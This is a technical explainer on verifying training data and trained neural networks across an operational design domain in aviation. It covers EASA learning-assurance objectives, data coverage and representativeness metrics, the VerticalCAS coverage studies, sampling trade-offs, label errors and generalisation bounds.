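# Verifying training data and trained models across the operational design domain

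## What must be verified, and why ordinary software checks are not enough

Verifying a machine-learning component means establishing, before it enters service, that it performs as specified in the conditions it will meet. Makers of aircraft, cars and trains have verified ordinary software for decades, using methods that assume somebody wrote the behaviour down, first as requirements and then as code. A machine-learning component's behaviour is instead derived from examples by a training procedure, so a verifier has to examine the examples as well as the trained model.

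The conditions also need a more exact description. Engineers declare them as an operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the component must work as specified. The term began in the car industry, but the most explicit requirements for checking a learned component across its ODD come from aviation, particularly the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Much of the vocabulary below comes from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a March 2024 concept paper that anticipates future rules but is not itself a rule.

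### A runway detector and its domain

EASA works through several designs, including a landing aid by the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, locates the runway and its corners in each image. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the intended glide path. A display shows the result to the pilot, who still flies the aircraft. Daedalean designed the system for light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day in good visibility.

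Five parameters can describe the ODD of a simplified version. The ranges in the table are illustrative. Daedalean's list is longer and includes altitude, lateral deviation, and the brightness and contrast of the image.

| Parameter | Declared range | Rare values inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 km or more | 3 to 4 km, in haze |
| Sun angle | any daytime position | low and straight ahead |
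| Runway type | paved, with or without markings | worn concrete, no markings |
| Distance to runway | 5 km down to 200 m | none: every approach passes through them all |
| Camera state | clean or lightly soiled lens | insect remains on the lens |

These parameters depend on one another. When visibility is 3 km, no camera can pick out a runway 5 km away, so the permitted distance has to shrink as visibility falls. EASA expects the ODD to account for such dependencies, and calls a combination outside the intended function an infeasible corner case. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a take-off from a standstill at 15,000 feet, which is infeasible because no airport has a runway that high.

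Most landings take place in nominal conditions, meaning ordinary and frequent ones. EASA defines an edge case as a situation that is rare on one parameter, such as a low sun straight ahead, and a corner case as one that is rare on two or more at once, such as the same sun shining through haze. Kaakai and colleagues instead define an edge case as having exactly one parameter at an end of its permitted range. The definitions differ, for example, at a distance of exactly 200 metres, which is the lower end of the declared range but is not rare, because the aircraft passes it on every approach. Rarity is the more useful criterion for a learned component, because examples are scarce where conditions are rare, wherever in the range those conditions fall. It is also harder to apply, because it requires knowing how often each condition occurs, while the extremes can be read from the specification.

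### Training, and the three data sets

Training starts from a collection of images *x*₁ … *x*ₙ on which people have marked the correct corner positions *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, the labels. A network with weights *w* turns an image *x* into an estimate *f*(*x*; *w*). A loss function *L* converts the distance between estimate and label into a penalty, and training searches for weights that make the average penalty small:

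minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

For each batch of images, a program runs the images through the network, calculates the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Eventually the developers stop training and freeze the weights. EASA's guidance applies only to models frozen before approval, not to ones that keep changing in service.

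Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. They compute the loss above on the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, which may differ in the number of layers or the size of the steps in the search. They keep the test set for an independent evaluation of the final version. The sets are separate because a network with millions of weights can fit its training images very closely, including their peculiarities, and do much worse on other images. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error in operation. Developers can't measure the error in operation beforehand, so they use the test set to estimate it.

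Randomly splitting the frames does not keep the training and test sets independent, because successive frames from one approach are almost identical. If one is used for training and the next for testing, a good result may reflect little more than memorisation. Daedalean therefore divided its data by runway and by landing, so that the test set would not consist only of runways the network had trained on. Separate groups assembled the development data and the test data, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase.

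Even a clean test set can become unreliable with repeated use. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that evaluating several models on it without careful control can invalidate the guarantees about generalisation. Developers who try twenty versions and keep the one with the best test score are using the test set as a second validation set. Repairing the data or the training after a poor test result causes a similar problem, and EASA notes that the developer may then have to build a new test set.

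### Why requirement tracing and code coverage break down

Airborne software normally follows the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Particular lines of code implement a requirement such as "suppress the alert below 200 feet". Reviewers can trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of lines and branches that the tests execute. If no test executes a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

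No single weight in a neural network implements a requirement such as "locate each runway corner to within three pixels in haze". The same weights produce the estimates in haze and in sunshine, and an engineer who reads that one weight equals 0.0173 cannot judge whether that value is right. Structural coverage is not a useful check either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage.

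The reason lies in how the program works. It consists largely of loops that multiply pixel values by weights, add up the products and pass the sums through a simple function, layer after layer. A photograph of a runway takes the processor through those loops, and so does a photograph of a car park. Replace the trained weights with random numbers and the loops still run, with the same perfect coverage figure and a useless output. (Neuron coverage, which counts activated neurons instead of executed lines, is an attempt at a better measure.)

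Ordinary software checks are still necessary. An indexing error in the loops would produce wrong outputs even if the weights were perfect, and EASA expects developers to apply the existing software and hardware standards to whatever runs on board. Those standards do not establish whether the training was adequate. EASA calls the work that must fill this gap learning assurance. It consists of planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component generalises and is robust enough for its purpose.

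### Good data with a bad model, and the reverse

A model can be poor even when the training images cover every part of the ODD and every label is exact. A network with too few weights cannot represent the relation between image and corners and makes errors everywhere, while one with very many may fit chance details of the training images. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, one of them worse in haze.

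Shortcuts are harder to spot. If many of the photographed runways have a hangar beside the threshold, the model may learn to rely on the hangar and could fail at a runway without one. EASA describes using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, to check the Daedalean system. Engineers use them to look for reliance on unusual runway markings or adjacent objects.

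A high test score can hide a network's failure under particular operating conditions. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, 50 of which show a low sun ahead, and the network fails only on those 50. It scores 99.5%, and removing those images would raise the score to 100%. Labelling errors can also inflate the score. If the annotators always mark the painted threshold where the specification means the edge of the pavement, the network learns their mistake and still scores well on a test set labelled by the same people. To counter this, Daedalean had several independent people label and check the data.

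Data-handling errors can be even harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that changes a data point's altitude from 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet, making it look like an ordinary record from the take-off phase.

Verifiers want a data set to be complete, meaning that it contains every required part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the proportions expected in operation. If one image in 100,000 combines a low sun with haze, a fair random sample of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Adding such images on purpose makes the data set more complete but less representative, so the plain average score no longer estimates the error rate in service. Auditors therefore need separate evidence for each property, including some measure of coverage, which is the share of the required parts of the ODD that a data set or test campaign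 has exercised.

All of this assumes that the ODD lists the right parameters. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, altitude and speed define the domain, but air temperature is missing. On a hotter day than any in the training data, altitude and speed can both have ordinary values even though the training did not cover the situation. Kaakai and colleagues call such data novelties and doubt that a monitor in service could catch them, because if it could detect the difference, the designers would already have listed the parameter. For the runway detector, a wet surface that reflects the sky might produce such novelties.

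### From normal-range and robustness tests to stability and robustness

DO-178C distinguishes normal-range tests from robustness tests. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, typically boundary values and some values from each class of inputs that the code handles the same way. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as an altitude beyond the valid range or a faulty start-up. For a routine that reads an altimeter, the specification defines which inputs are normal and which are abnormal.

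Images have no such line. Each image for the runway detector consists of 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 pixels in three colours), and in dense haze all of them are still within their valid range, even though the task is harder. Sorting inputs into classes is also less useful. In ordinary code, one test per class is good evidence because the same branch handles the whole class. A network has no branch for haze, so a correct answer on one hazy image is only weak evidence about the next.

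EASA keeps both ideas and moves the boundary between them. Its objective LM-12 requires the applicant, the company that seeks approval, to verify and document "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". (The constituent is the network together with the processing immediately before and after it.) Stability has a definition in symbols, with δ and ε as small positive numbers:

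if ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ, then ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε

A change in the input smaller than δ must change the output by less than ε. In practice, verifiers take images, add the disturbances they expect in service, such as sensor noise, and check that the estimated corners barely move. They test nominal cases, edge and corner cases, and singular points, where the function is not mathematically well behaved.

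A stable model can still be wrong. A network that placed the runway in the middle of every image would pass any stability test. Objective LM-13 therefore requires verification of "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions", meaning conditions that make the task harder. EASA's examples are snow and fog, and the tests should again include singular points and edge or corner cases within the ODD. A low sun ahead is therefore relevant to both objectives. The verifier adds a little noise to the low-sun image and measures how far the predicted runway corners move for LM-12, and checks whether the corners predicted from the original image are in the right place for LM-13.

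LM-13 also calls for tests with out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, whether or not it lies inside the ODD. A night landing falls outside the runway detector's ODD, but a pale concrete runway in desert dust might fall within every declared range and still be unlike anything in the training set. Adversarial test cases are not derived from any requirement but may disrupt the component's behaviour. Testers can find them by searching for input changes that mislead the model. In EASA's example, an attacker might project images onto a runway so that the landing aid warns the pilot of an object there. EASA considers formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of the network, promising for LM-13 but so far limited to local evaluations.

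Under another objective, LM-16, the applicant confirms that the verification is complete, including that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters. The runway detector's five parameters form ten pairs, but they also form ten triples. A plan based on pairs can miss a combination of three conditions, such as a low sun, haze and an unmarked runway.

### Failure cases and model failures

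In a failure case, something other than the model has already failed, such as a sensor or a part of the vehicle, whereas a model failure is a wrong output of the model itself. Either can happen without the other. For example, the network may find the runway through a cracked lens, or it may misidentify a taxiway as the runway on a clear day with an undamaged camera.

Kaakai and colleagues include system-health parameters in the ODD, alongside environmental parameters (weather, brightness) and operational ones (altitude, speed). The health parameters specify whether the component must work only while everything else does, or must also handle deterioration, failed sensors or a damaged control surface. This choice determines whether a bad result counts as a model failure. If the ODD includes a camera with dead pixels, the network must find the runway despite them, and a misplaced runway corner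 is a model failure. If the ODD excludes such a camera, another part of the system must detect the fault and withhold the output. Daedalean's design disables its guidance when it detects out-of-distribution images or estimates high uncertainty.

Neither LM-12 nor LM-13 mentions failed equipment, though sensor noise comes close. A developer who leaves system health out of the ODD could arguably meet the wording of both without a single test image from a broken camera. The safety assessment of the whole system must then cover camera failure, and the fault detection needs separate evidence.

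### The W-shaped process

In 2020 EASA and Daedalean arranged these activities in a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to design and back up through verification, and the W adds a second V for learning. Cima and colleagues list requirements first, then data management, preparation of the learning process, training, and verification of the trained model, the stage that includes LM-12 and LM-13. Engineers then convert the model for the on-board computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The last two steps are an independent check of the data and the learning, and verification against the original requirements.

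## Audits of the data: completeness, representativeness and labels

Before anyone trains a network on the data, an auditor can check whether they contain the situations the ODD describes. EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into small boxes, which it calls hypercubes, and counting the data points in each. The auditor chooses the parameters, removes combinations that can't occur, divides each parameter's range into bins, and looks for combinations of bins that hold no data.

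Take the runway detector again. Suppose the auditor divides visibility into four ranges, the sun's position into six, runway surfaces into four types, distance into five bands of about a kilometre and the state of the lens into three. That makes 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,440 combinations. A camera can't see a runway 4 to 5 km away when visibility is only 3 to 4 km, so 72 of them drop out and 1,368 remain. These form the checklist, and the coverage ratio is

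*r* = (feasible combinations holding at least one data point) / (all feasible combinations)

A data set is complete, at this level of detail, when *r* = 1.

The ratio depends heavily on which parameters the auditor picked. A sixth parameter with five values, such as how wet the runway is, would lengthen the list to 6,840 combinations. Leaving it out makes the ratio look better because the auditor ignores every gap that involves a wet runway. Merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, also shortens the list, but it may combine conditions that affect the network differently. EASA wants subject-matter experts to review the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies.

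Experts often find the interdependencies the hardest part, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the ODD from recordings. They surround each recorded point with a bell-shaped function and treat a condition as inside the ODD if the combined value of the functions is high enough there. This avoids a weakness of the convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points), which may enclose conditions outside the true domain. But the approach is circular for an audit of completeness, because any condition absent from the recording flights is missing from the derived ODD and therefore from the checklist.

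### The VerticalCAS coverage study

VerticalCAS is an experimental collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured how much of the system's five-variable ODD their earlier simulations had covered.

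| Variable | Declared range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

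Reducing two of the variables to a single bin removed 99.7% of the combinations. Two constraints then shortened the list further. One of them removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. A near mid-air collision means a vertical separation below 100 ft, and the own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. With *τ* seconds left, only altitude differences up to

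*h*max(*τ*) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × *τ*)

can still lead to a conflict. At 10 seconds the limit is 633 ft, and from about 26 seconds upwards every altitude in the ODD counts. The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

Together the constraints left 76,416 combinations. The simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which filled 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36%) but only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%). The constraints thus discard more than two-thirds of the filled combinations. Nobody had designed these simulations to cover the ODD, so the low coverage is not evidence against VerticalCAS. The result does show that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage, since successive rows from one flight path tend to fall into the same few bins. The analysis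 also lists the 74,415 empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulated encounters.

Checking coverage with the shortened list may miss gaps in the data. Stefani and colleagues leave out the previous advisory because it is there to stop the advice from flickering between climb and descend, and it doesn't describe where the aircraft are. But it can only prevent flickering by influencing the output. The right advice for the same positions and speeds may differ depending on whether the pilot is already following a "climb" advisory, and a filled bin may contain only one of the nine possible previous advisories.

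The intruder's vertical rate is missing from the shortened list for a different reason: the intruder flew level in every simulated encounter. The ODD still allows it to climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, so even 100% coverage of the shortened list would provide no evidence about intruders that climb or descend.

Both constraints also assume that the intruder flies level. If the intruder can also close the gap at 3,200 ft/min, the altitude limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 ft, and the study notes that the two rates must be added in that case. The rule about diverging encounters has a more serious problem, because it can remove encounters in which the aircraft are converging. Suppose the own aircraft is 400 ft below the intruder and descending at 500 ft/min. The rule removes this encounter, but if the intruder is descending at 2,500 ft/min, the gap will close in 12 seconds.

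Even for level intruders, the constraints are not equally safe. The altitude limit holds whatever the network advises, because it assumes only that the aircraft can't exceed its maximum vertical rate. Removing the diverging encounters also assumes that the network won't give advice that makes the aircraft converge. A faulty network might tell a pilot who is safely descending away from an intruder to climb, and the checklist would contain no test that could expose the fault. Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. For the diverging encounters, that is true only if the network gives sensible advice, which is part of what verifiers need to find out.

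### What a filled bin shows

A single data point fills a bin, whether the network's advice at that point was right or wrong. Each VerticalCAS bin spans 30 ft of altitude, 200 ft/min of vertical rate and one second. If the correct advice changes within a bin, one point tests only one side of the change.

Stefani and colleagues compare this with the computer scientist Jeffrey Voas's model of software faults, in which a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the execution corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a bin corresponds to the first condition, executing the code. They add that a network may represent two very different inputs almost identically, or two neighbouring inputs very differently, so covering the inputs evenly does not guarantee that the network's internal representations are covered evenly.

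One obvious improvement is to require more than one example. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, applied a minimum count to nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. They described each half-second snapshot as a network of lanes, vehicles and crossings, and searched it for nine patterns, such as "approaching an intersection" or "on a roundabout". Each scene type is the set of patterns found together. If a scene type *s* occurs *c*(*s*) times and the auditor wants at least *n* examples, then

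coverage(*s*) = min(*n*, *c*(*s*)) / *n*

Examples can be scarce even for conditions that are not adverse, such as roundabouts. Of the 179,144 snapshots from Singapore, 116,838 were taken on a straight road and 287 on a roundabout, which is less than two and a half minutes of driving. Of the 72,480 from Boston, 50 were on a roundabout, or 25 seconds. Another 5,457 snapshots from Singapore and 1,618 from Boston matched none of the nine patterns, apparently because the car was somewhere like a car park. An auditor should look closely at unmatched snapshots, since they are one of the few signs that the checklist has gaps.

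Braat and colleagues also tested whether coverage predicts performance. They trained a trajectory planner, a network that proposes the car's path, on the Singapore data and ran it on scenes from Boston. They gave each scene a competence score, its coverage in the Singapore data multiplied by (1 − complexity), where complexity reflects the number and variety of objects and the movement of other road users. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were between −0.087 and −0.103, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error.

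This may be partly because an unfamiliar scene can still be easy. In one low-scoring example, the planner correctly kept the car still behind a stationary vehicle. The descriptions may also omit things that matter to the planner. The experiment covers one planner and two cities, and its score mixes coverage with complexity, so it does not test coverage alone. Still, it gives little support for using a high count to predict good performance, and counts are more useful for finding what is missing from the data.

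### Measuring representativeness

A data set can fill every bin and still have the wrong proportions. To check the proportions, an auditor needs a target distribution (the share of the data that should fall into each bin) and a measure of how far the data depart from it. In August 2026 the DLR group applied three such measures to simulation data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, which advises pilots to turn (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*).

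Let *p*ᵢ be the target share of bin *i*, *q*ᵢ the observed share and *n* the number of data points. The measures are then

χ² = *n* Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² / *p*ᵢ

*V* = √(χ² / *n*)

*D*KL = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option, checks whether chance alone could explain the differences. With enough data, the test almost always rejects that explanation. Suppose ten bins should each hold 10% of the data, but five hold 10.1% and five hold 9.9%. For 1,000 points χ² is 0.1, and for two million it is 200. The usual limit for ten bins is about 17, so the test rejects the larger data set over a discrepancy too small to matter in engineering practice.

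In the study, time to closest approach was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, but the test rejected uniformity however many bins the group used. The group attributes this to the sample size. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but neighbouring rows are not, because they come from continuous flight paths.

Cramér's *V* divides out the sample size, so in the ten-bin example it is 0.01 for both data sets. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*KL, is zero when the proportions match and grows fastest when a bin that should hold data has almost none. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the group gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. With natural logarithms, an empty bin that should have held 1% of the data then adds 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.09. A share of one in a billion would add 0.16 instead, so KL scores are comparable only between audits that treat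 empty bins the same way.

The group rates a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding limits for *V* are 0.1 and 0.4. EASA sets no such limits, and the group presents its own as engineering guidance.

| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude (vertical) | normal | 89.65% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
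| Own vertical rate (vertical) | normal | 64.35% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | uniform | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.001, excellent |
| Bearing of intruder (horizontal) | uniform | 99.41% | 1.12, fail | 0.28, moderate |
| Relative heading (horizontal) | uniform | 95.29% | 1.16, fail | 0.56, fail |

Relative altitude illustrates the difference between completeness and representativeness. The data cover nearly 90% of the bins, but most points lie within 500 ft of the intruder's altitude, whereas the target distribution is much more spread out over ±2,800 ft.

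However, the two scores for altitude are hard to reconcile. Each empty bin adds its whole target share to *V*², so a *V* of 0.17 would mean that empty bins account for less than 3% of the target. The KL divergence would then be below 0.5, not 1.04. Elsewhere in the study, the group describes *V* as also normalised by the degrees of freedom, which for 100 bins would make it about ten times smaller. If the published values include this division, the altitude's *V* by the formula above is about 1.7, a clear fail. Every parameter in the table that failed on KL would then also fail on *V*.

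The targets are a larger source of doubt. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking them, in order of preference, from real operations, reference simulations, physical reasoning and expert judgement. For this demonstration, however, they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the poor altitude score may partly reflect an unrealistic target.

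They also compare one parameter at a time. Suppose a tenth of all landings take place in haze and a tenth with a low sun. A set of runway images could match both shares exactly and still have no image with both haze and a low sun.

### One classifier, three accuracies

The proportions of the data change the test result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises customers in Germany an accuracy of 90%. Two testers each collect 1,000 images.

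| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, though neither made a mistake in labelling or counting. Both could have arrived at 90.7% by weighting their results with the real ratio of dogs to cats, roughly three to four:

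3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%

For an ODD, the same calculation requires a probability for every class of situation. Wiesbrock proposes starting from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations, and attaching a probability to each class it defines. His main example is an automatic train, with its track, signals, weather and other traffic.

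There are too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand, so the modeller enters how often each value, such as strong or weak wind, occurs on its own and uses simple functions to describe dependencies, such as warmer temperatures in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can draw new test cases from the model or use it to re-weight old results. They can also compare its proportions with those of the training data, which may reveal a bias that nobody noticed during collection.

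Re-weighting can't fill in a class that the test set lacks, and a class with only a few images can get a large weight, which makes the total less certain. The classes must also be fine enough. If the classifier does badly on black dogs, the tester needs to know the share of black dogs, not just of dogs. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep subdividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but he concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources. He argues that even a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

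### Equal coverage or sampling by frequency

The DLR coverage study and Wiesbrock's report conflict. Stefani and colleagues require a data point in every feasible bin, however unlikely, and would let developers leave out combinations of negligible probability only if the certification authority agrees. Wiesbrock objects to selecting test cases by combination because this ignores how often the combinations occur, so the resulting accuracy doesn't refer to any real environment.

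Each approach has a price, and a rare adverse case shows it best. Assume, as before, that one image in 100,000 combines a low sun with haze. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of random test cases needed to estimate a failure rate *p* to within ±*d*:

*n* ≥ (*z* / *d*)² × *p*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the runway detector fails on about 0.1% of images and the tester wants to know that figure to within 0.05 percentage points, *n* comes to about 15,400. That gives a sound estimate for the ODD as a whole. The chance that the sample contains even one image with a low sun in haze is 14%.

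A tester could spend a similar budget on ten images for each of the 1,368 combinations on the checklist. This guarantees that low sun in haze appears. But if the detector gets all ten images of one combination right, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The common combinations, in which most landings happen, get no more images than the rest, so the plain average over all 13,680 images does not estimate the failure rate in service.

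Frequency sampling gives a meaningful average but almost no information about rare conditions, while equal coverage gives a little information about every condition but no meaningful average. For a safety case, the lack of information about rare conditions is usually the more serious problem, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway requires its system to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. The system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, but the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the requirement allows.

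His solution is to hold the characteristic fixed, sample everything else in the proportions that occur with it, and apply the requirement to each group separately. The same approach would work for haze or a low sun, and it resolves much of the dispute. Testers can choose how many images to include for each important condition, keep natural proportions within it, and then use the known frequencies of the conditions to calculate the overall failure rate. This is stratified sampling, one of the methods that EASA lists for data collection. Someone must still decide which conditions need their own group, and the frequencies of rare conditions are the hardest to estimate.

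Wiesbrock wants training data to be in realistic proportions too, since unbalanced data distort what the model learns. But training minimises the average loss, and errors on one image in 100,000 barely change that average. Developers who want the network to cope with a rare condition, such as a low sun in haze, therefore have good reason to include more photographed or synthetic images of it than would be realistic.

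EASA asks for completeness and representativeness in all three data sets. In the August study by Stefani and colleagues, developers check representativeness first, then completeness, and start again whenever either check leads to new data. Filling the bins for rare conditions tends to move the proportions away from the target again. Developers can avoid repeating the checks indefinitely by declaring a separate target for the training data, with a higher share of rare conditions than in operations, and recording the reason.

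### Covering pairs and triples

When the full list of combinations is too long, testers can check combinations of fewer parameters instead. *t*-way coverage is the share of all feasible combinations of values for *t* parameters that occur in at least one test. These combinations are pairs when *t* = 2 and triples when *t* = 3. When *t* equals the number of parameters, *t*-way coverage is the same as full bin coverage.

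The runway detector's 1,368 combinations contain only 190 feasible pairs of values, and each image covers ten of them. Covering every feasible pair takes at least 30 images, since six sun positions and five distances alone make 30 pairs, but with careful selection the test set need not be much larger. Covering every feasible triple takes at least 120 images (6 sun positions × 5 distances × 4 runway surfaces).

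A pairwise plan greatly reduces the number of combinations to cover, and EASA's LM-16 calls for pairwise coverage. Combinatorial testing comes from ordinary software, where a fault often depends on only two or three settings. It is less clear whether this holds for neural networks, so the triples that a pairwise plan misses may matter more for them.

The August study also mentions CACTus, a framework that combines this kind of testing with expert judgement to choose a manageable set of scenarios from an ODD. It notes that the framework doesn't measure how representative those scenarios are. Wiesbrock's objection also applies here. Pairwise selection is a reasonable way to look for failures, but its pass rate should not be read as a success rate in service.

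### Tools for images and speech

Bins work well for VerticalCAS because its inputs are a few numbers, but no list of parameters can describe everything in an image. EASA points out that nobody could codify every possible background, and that checking only simple features such as brightness may be too shallow.

Between 2022 and 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for better tools for EASA in a project called MLEAP, funded by the European Union. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports that they reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones that they knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic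 controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

EASA's guidance describes several methods from the project's interim report. Principal component analysis reduces data with many dimensions to two or three so that it can be plotted. The auditor then looks for dense clusters, which may indicate overrepresented data, and empty areas, which may indicate missing data. An entropy-based analysis measures how varied or complex the samples are, and could identify regions so complex that they need more data. A similarity analysis compares two data sets sample by sample, for example to check whether the test set resembles the training set.

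The methods produced usable information about images and tables of numbers, but those applied to speech embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a network converts recorded speech) produced nothing helpful. Most of the tools had been designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even some of the fifteen or so factors. The MLEAP Consortium calls their output "fuzzy" and concludes that experts must still interpret it. It dismissed few of the methods outright, but found none expressive enough to use alone.

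An empty area in a plot might reflect a condition missing from the data, a condition that can't occur, or the way the analysis compressed the data. The tool can't distinguish these cases, but an expert who knows the ODD and looks at the neighbouring images often can. The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model to find where the data fell short.

The 2026 DLR studies have since produced the numerical scores that MLEAP found lacking, but only for inputs that consist of a few numbers, not for images.

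### Labels, cleaning and traceability

Bin counts and tests of proportion do not show whether the labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used data sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used a program to flag suspicious labels and had people check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also showed that correcting the labels could change which of two networks performed better.

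Those were public research collections. A carefully managed aviation data set ought to have fewer label errors, and it may need far fewer. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect network scores about 99%, so testers cannot use that set to confirm a requirement of 99.9%.

Having two people label each image helps catch errors if their mistakes are independent. If each mislabels 2% of the images, both will mislabel the same image only 0.04% of the time, and most of the other errors will show up as disagreements. Their mistakes are not independent when both misread the instructions in the same way. They are probably also less independent in haze, where neither person can see the runway corner clearly, so the labels are likely to be worst in the conditions for which images are scarcest.

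EASA expects the applicant to write annotation requirements and check the labels against them, including when an outside supplier does the labelling. It also lists other errors to look for, including faults already in the source, using different cameras in development and operation, and relying on a single source of data.

Cleaning data can introduce errors. EASA's examples of cleaning include removing outliers and filling in missing values, often with an average. An image washed out by a low sun looks like an outlier, but deleting it removes an edge case. A gap in a radar track may be the only trace of a sensor that briefly stopped working. Filling the gap with an average removes that failure case from the data set and adds a value that was never measured. EASA therefore asks for a mechanism to ensure that the data still meet their quality requirements after every transformation.

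Traceability allows an auditor to reconstruct such decisions. EASA wants an unambiguous link from each data set back to its source, through all the intermediate versions, and every operation should be reproducible. For a runway image, the record would include the flight, the camera, the original file, each change to the pixels, and the instructions that the annotators followed. If an auditor discovers that one altitude was changed from 20,000 to 2,000 feet, they can use the record to find the faulty conversion and every other data point that passed through it. If the data come from outside, EASA allows the applicant to begin tracing them at a later stage, as long as the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point.

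## Statistical theory: what generalisation bounds guarantee

A data audit describes the images that developers have collected, but not how well a network trained on them will perform on images from later flights. To address this, statistical learning theory adds a margin to the error measured on the collected data to account for what developers could not measure. This margin is a generalisation bound, and EASA asks for one in objective LM-04: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

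No bound is certain, because the developers may have been unlucky with their data and photographed mostly easy runways. If *G* is the size of the generalisation gap, a bound has the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the margin and δ the risk of an unlucky draw. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the gap stays below one percentage point for more than 95% of the data sets that the developers could have drawn. The 95% refers to the draw of the data. It is not the probability that the next landing goes well, and nothing in a particular data set reveals whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

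### From one model to every possible model

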